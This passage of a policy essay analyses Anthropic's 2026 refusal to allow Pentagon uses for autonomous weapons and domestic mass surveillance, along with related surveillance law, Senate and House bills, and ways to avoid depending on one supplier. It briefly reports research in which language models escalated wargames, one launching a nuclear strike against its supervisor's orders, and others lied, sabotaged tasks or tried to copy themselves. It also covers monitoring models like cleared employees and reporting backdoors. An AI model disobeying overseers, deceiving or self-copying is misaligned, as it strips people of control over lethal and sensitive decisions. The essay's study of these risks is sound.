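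A contract that allows "all lawful uses" would not permit deliberate attacks on civilians, because the law of war applies to every weapon. But an official can violate an internal Pentagon policy such as Directive 3000.09 without breaking the law. Unless the contract separately requires compliance with the directive, the supplier must rely on the Pentagon to follow a policy that the Pentagon controls.

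### The gap in surveillance law

Michael also relied on existing surveillance law. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires a court order to wiretap people inside the country for intelligence purposes. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company.

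These rules mostly concern information that the government collects itself or forces someone to hand over. The Court did not decide in *Carpenter* whether an agency needs a warrant to *buy* similar records. Data brokers sell location histories from phone apps and other sources. The records may not include names, but a phone that spends every night at one address and every weekday at another is easy to link to a person. A buyer can then add browsing records and see which other phones were often nearby. An analyst could do this by hand for a few suspects, and AI could do it for millions of people.

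This is why Amodei thought the word "lawful" offered little protection. The Pentagon could truthfully promise not to conduct illegal surveillance and still build profiles of much of the population from data it had bought.

Michael could answer that Congress knows about the practice and has let it continue. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying certain records that they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never voted on it. Bills fail for many reasons, including a lack of time, so this one's failure is poor evidence that the public approves of the purchases.

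### When a maker says its product is unsafe

Anthropic held that a supplier may refuse to allow uses that its product cannot perform safely. A manufacturer often knows better than its customer how a product fails, and Anthropic told the court that its view of Claude came from training and testing the model.

Some researchers outside Anthropic share the concern. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that current safety methods cannot guarantee that frontier models will be reliable in military settings. Both work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory but wrote in a personal capacity.

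They cite a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had five off-the-shelf language models play the leaders of rival nations. The models could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were more common, but all five models escalated to some degree, sometimes in sudden, hard-to-predict ways. Most also produced rare cases of violent or nuclear escalation. Xu and colleagues found similar behavior in 12 newer models in 2025. Better reasoning did not remove the danger, and in some simulations a model launched a nuclear strike against its supervisor's orders.

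These results are a good reason to keep language models away from decisions about starting or widening a war. They are much weaker evidence of whether a system can tell a tank from a bus, which is closer to what an autonomous weapon has to do. The models were also older than those now on sale, and they were playing a game. Anthropic's claim about Claude may well have been right when Amodei made it, but it needs to be tested again with each new generation of models.

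A supplier's expertise is also limited. Anthropic might know how often Claude picks the wrong target, but the Pentagon knows more about how often soldiers make the same mistake, what the enemy is doing and what happens if nobody fires. Whether Claude's error rate is acceptable depends on all three.

The safety argument also supports only one of the two red lines well. Amodei's main objection to mass surveillance was moral, and it would remain even if Claude did the job perfectly. His refusal alone could not protect anyone from surveillance, because the Pentagon could look for a vendor that would accept "all lawful uses".

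### What a company's limit is worth

In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (Center for American Progress, October 2026), Allison McManus urged Congress to write "robust guardrails" into the defense act for fiscal year 2027. Much of the case for legislation rests on the weakness of company limits. These limits bind only the company that sets them, that company can drop them, and the public never agreed to them.

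The events of 2026 support the first of these complaints. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic, much as Amazon and Microsoft took over work on Project Maven after Google left. Anthropic's history supports the second. The company loosened its usage policy for the government in stages, and by the end of the talks it was willing to give up almost everything except the two red lines. It has kept those despite serious harm to its business, but a new chief executive or a bad year could lead it to drop them.

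The third complaint also applies to the Pentagon's contract terms, which the public did not vote on either. But the Pentagon, unlike Anthropic, answers to Congress.

Anthropic's rivals now supply the military under Hegseth's policy that every AI contract must permit "any lawful use". *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models now run on the Pentagon's classified networks and that more than 1.3 million people use GenAI.mil.

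That policy is hard to reconcile with descriptions of OpenAI's agreement as similar to Anthropic's. If OpenAI did obtain comparable limits, the Pentagon must have either made an exception to the memorandum or agreed to wording that closely follows existing law and policy. Such wording would be much easier for the Pentagon to accept, but it would give the public much less protection.

How far a contract limits the Pentagon would depend on its exact wording. If it required the Pentagon to follow Directive 3000.09 as it stood on the day of signing, the Pentagon could not loosen the rule for that contract by rewriting the directive. If it referred to the directive "as amended", the Pentagon could do so, and the supplier could do little more than object.

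Enforcement is a problem whatever the wording, as a comparison of the main kinds of limit shows.

| Kind of limit | What it adds to existing law | How a supplier could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| A promise to obey the law and Pentagon policy | A duty under the contract, and more if the contract fixes the policy's current text | Sue or stop supplying, if it learns of a breach |
| A ban on a lawful use, such as Anthropic's red lines | A real restriction on the Pentagon | Sue or stop supplying, if it learns of a breach |
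| Monitoring by the supplier | A chance of finding a breach | Only with access to classified systems |
| Refusals trained into the model | A restriction that works without anyone watching | The model declines the request |

A company that supplies a model for classified systems usually cannot see how the military uses it, and Anthropic could not. If the company heard about a breach, it would have trouble proving it in court because the evidence would be classified. It could stop supplying new versions, but the Pentagon would still have its existing copy and would have a new reason to call the company unreliable.

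Trained refusals avoid these problems and are the most enforceable kind of limit, because nobody has to discover a breach. But the appeals court in Washington treated this kind of limit as a supply chain risk. Under that ruling, a company that relies on trained refusals gives the Pentagon grounds to exclude that company. This applies to OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic.

Company limits can therefore delay a use or make it embarrassing, but they are unlikely to prevent it for long. The delay may still have been useful. Senators introduced several bills on military AI in the months after Anthropic's refusal, and the dispute may have helped prompt them.

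### The Senate committee's rules for autonomous weapons

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the 2027 defense bill in June by 18 votes to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. Its AI rules largely follow a bill from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted those rules into the main text. The Reed and Coons bill appears to be the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), whose stated purposes begin with a policy "on maximizing autonomy".

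The committee wanted more autonomous weapons, under clearer rules. As the Arms Control Association reported, it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also gave some content to "appropriate levels of human judgment". Under the committee's text, a system would have to:

- let operators supervise it, and intervene or stop it;
- include a fail-safe that returns it to manual control;
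- give its controllers enough data to monitor it;
- keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets;
- comply with the law of armed conflict, treaties and Pentagon policy.

The committee would also write the existing review process into law, set testing standards, and create a central record of failures and near misses. It would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

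Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, contributed language meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). The committee's phrase, "ultimate human responsibility", is weaker than a requirement that a human approve each strike, because an officer can be responsible for a machine's choice without having made it. The rules would make autonomous weapons easier to supervise and their mistakes easier to investigate, but would allow weapons that Anthropic's red line ruled out.

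The committee did less about surveillance, Anthropic's other concern. Its text had less specific protections for Americans than the competing bills from other Democratic senators, so it would leave that concern largely unresolved.

### Gillibrand's bill and the two red lines

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, came much closer to turning the red lines into law. Her bill of 2 June, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would bar the Pentagon from developing, buying or using an autonomous weapon unless it fits a listed exception. The exceptions include semi-autonomous weapons, as well as supervised systems that defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against fast or massed attacks and fire only at objects such as missiles and drones, never at people.

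Gillibrand's bill would allow one of Michael's scenarios, the automated laser that defends a sleeping base from drones, if an operator could intervene and stop it. Another of his scenarios, the proposed Golden Dome missile shield, is harder to fit into the bill's exceptions. The exception for defending a specific area or asset would have to be stretched a long way to cover the whole country. Another exception covers intercepting surface-to-air missiles, but those target aircraft, and Golden Dome would mainly face missiles aimed at the ground. The bill may therefore be stricter on missile defense than Anthropic, which said it would allow it.

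A law's effect could depend a good deal on how it defines the weapons it covers. Gillibrand's bill covers a weapon that can select *and* engage targets by itself. Another bill in the U.S. Congress, S. 4697, covers one that can "identify, select, or engage" them. Read literally, the "or" would cover a weapon that only identifies targets and leaves a human to decide whether to fire.

Gillibrand would forbid the Pentagon to use AI on information about Americans in the United States to match a person's identity across datasets, track their habits, map their contacts, give them a threat score or keep a file on them. The ban would apply even to information the Pentagon had bought lawfully, which addresses Amodei's worry about purchased records. The Pentagon could still use AI to defend its networks or to warn of a specific and credible threat to its people and bases.

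A separate clause on purchased data is weaker. It would stop the Pentagon from using AI to acquire or analyze such data for the "primary purpose" of getting around legal protections, but an agency could usually name some other main purpose. The bill also covers only the Pentagon, which includes the National Security Agency, so it would not restrict the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security.

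Some of the bill's other provisions concern trust in suppliers. Every supplier of the most advanced models would have 72 hours to report poisoned training data or unauthorized changes to its safety filters, and seven days to report a backdoor or seriously worrying model behavior. The Michael Memo raised the same dangers. A company planning sabotage would not report itself, but the rule would help against a spy or a disgruntled employee.

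The bill's internal checks depend heavily on who carries them out. An official of at least under secretary rank would have to approve each high-risk use in writing, after testing and legal review. Hegseth would choose that official and could choose Michael.

### The House bill, supplier restrictions and where the bills stand

The House proposal would leave more to the Pentagon. The May subcommittee text of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 itself, and the Pentagon would decide how much human involvement to require. The new policy would also have to cover AI that recommends or strongly influences decisions about force, such as software that ranks targets for a human to approve. This extension is useful because people in a hurry may accept the software's ranking without checking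 it.

Lawmakers also considered how much control a supplier should have. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its bill, contractors would have to justify restrictions on technical data, and troops could repair their own equipment in urgent conditions. These provisions target suppliers that keep the military dependent on them for information and repairs. They don't directly address usage limits like Anthropic's, though they reflect a similar impatience with vendors. Another proposal, in a defense spending bill, would bar the government from designating a domestic company as a supply chain risk because it declined contract terms. The two ideas are compatible, since Congress can reduce a supplier's control over equipment the military has already bought and still protect the supplier's right to refuse a sale.

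None of the 2027 defense bill's provisions had become law by early December. In July, a Senate vote to take up the committee's version failed 50 to 46, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), because such votes need 60 in favor. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) notes that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee.

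A later text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 8 December. It provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. Negotiators often change or drop provisions at this stage, so the June rules are better evidence of what the Senate committee wanted than of what the Pentagon will have to do.

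This slow progress is the main weakness in the case for leaving the matter to Congress. In the roughly six months the Pentagon took to replace Claude on its networks, Congress produced only a set of drafts.

### How a military can avoid depending on one supplier

Part of the Pentagon's complaint was about its dependence on a single model, not about who should make the rules. It had only one frontier model on its classified systems, so it had to work within that model's limits. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) suggests a way to avoid this. It defines "decision sovereignty" as a state keeping control over what AI output may be used for, which model handles each task, when models change, what the system refuses, what it records, and who gives final approval.

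They point out that a supplier can erode this control without meaning harm. It can build in refusals, update a model in ways that change its answers, or threaten to withdraw. It can also keep its methods secret, so operators cannot tell why a model refused. Military staff may also get used to working within one product's limits.

Wei and Shu's remedy is to put a layer of government-owned software between the models and the people who use them. When an intelligence officer asks for likely missile launch sites in a region, for example, the software sends the request to one company's model and, if that model refuses or fails, to another company's. Both models return answers in the same format, so the rest of the system works with either. The software then applies the military's own rules, sends the answer to a human for review, and logs each step. Wei and Shu also want buyers to ask whether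 a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or pulled out.

They offer a design and an argument but no experiment, and the design has limits. Government software can send a refused request to another model, but it cannot make a model do something it was trained to refuse. If every good model refuses the same request, a second supplier doesn't help. Keeping several models tested and ready on classified networks also costs money. The House text would help with that by creating a framework for bringing new models into Pentagon systems quickly.

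The approach still fits the facts of this dispute better than a supply chain designation did. Michael was already looking for "redundancy" in January, and the Pentagon later managed to remove Claude. If the Pentagon had been able to switch models from the start, an unexpected refusal would have been only a nuisance, and Anthropic would have had far less leverage.

Replaceable models would further weaken company red lines, because the military could send any request to whichever supplier objected least, and this makes public rules more important. Wei and Shu's design includes one such rule, that a model's output may never directly trigger the use of force. The rule is close to Anthropic's red line on weapons, but the state would own it and could enforce it. Golden Dome, with its 90-second window, would probably break this rule.

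Pistillo and colleagues address a different kind of dependence, on a supplier's assurance that its model will behave. They propose that the government treat an AI model much like an employee with a security clearance, by testing it in the conditions where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and revoking its access if it behaves badly. They cite research in which models lied, sabotaged tasks or tried to copy themselves, but note that behavior in staged tests may not carry over to real use. Their proposal would apply equally to every supplier and reduce the Pentagon's need to judge whether a company's leaders are trustworthy, a judgment on which most of the case against Anthropic depended.

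### The evidence that would decide it

The argument about weapons is partly a question of fact that tests could answer. Testers could give an AI system and human crews the same targets, mixed with decoys, civilians and soldiers trying to surrender, while jamming their signals. They could count the wrongful strikes and missed threats for each, then measure how often a human supervisor catches the system's mistakes in the time available. If the system did at least as well as the crews, Amodei's objection to lethal autonomy would be much weaker, though the theologians who backed Anthropic would still object.

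If the system did worse, the next question would be whether the Pentagon's reviewers stopped it. A record of weapons they had rejected or sent back would best support Michael's view that the military's own rules are enough.

Little public evidence supports the claim that company limits get in the way of operations. It consists mainly of the CDC's trouble with the commercial Claude, some hypothetical attacks, and the Washington court's brief mention of past refusals. The Pentagon could count the requests that models refused on its classified systems and report how each refusal affected operations. It may already have some of the data, since Claude Gov had a monitor that scored every prompt for risk.

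The most useful evidence on surveillance would be what data about Americans the Pentagon buys and how it uses AI on them. Michael said that spying on Americans was "not our business". If that is true, a ban like Gillibrand's would barely restrict the Pentagon, and strong opposition from the Pentagon would cast doubt on his claim.

No test can determine whether a government should be able to build detailed profiles of people it does not suspect of anything. Engineers at Anthropic and the Pentagon have no special knowledge of that question, so the case for a public law is stronger on surveillance than on weapons. Until Congress passes one, a supplier's refusal to allow such surveillance is a weak protection, but it is better than a contract clause that permits any use Congress has not yet forbidden.

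Weapons testing may also be slow to start. The Senate committee would have the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation test autonomous systems under realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.
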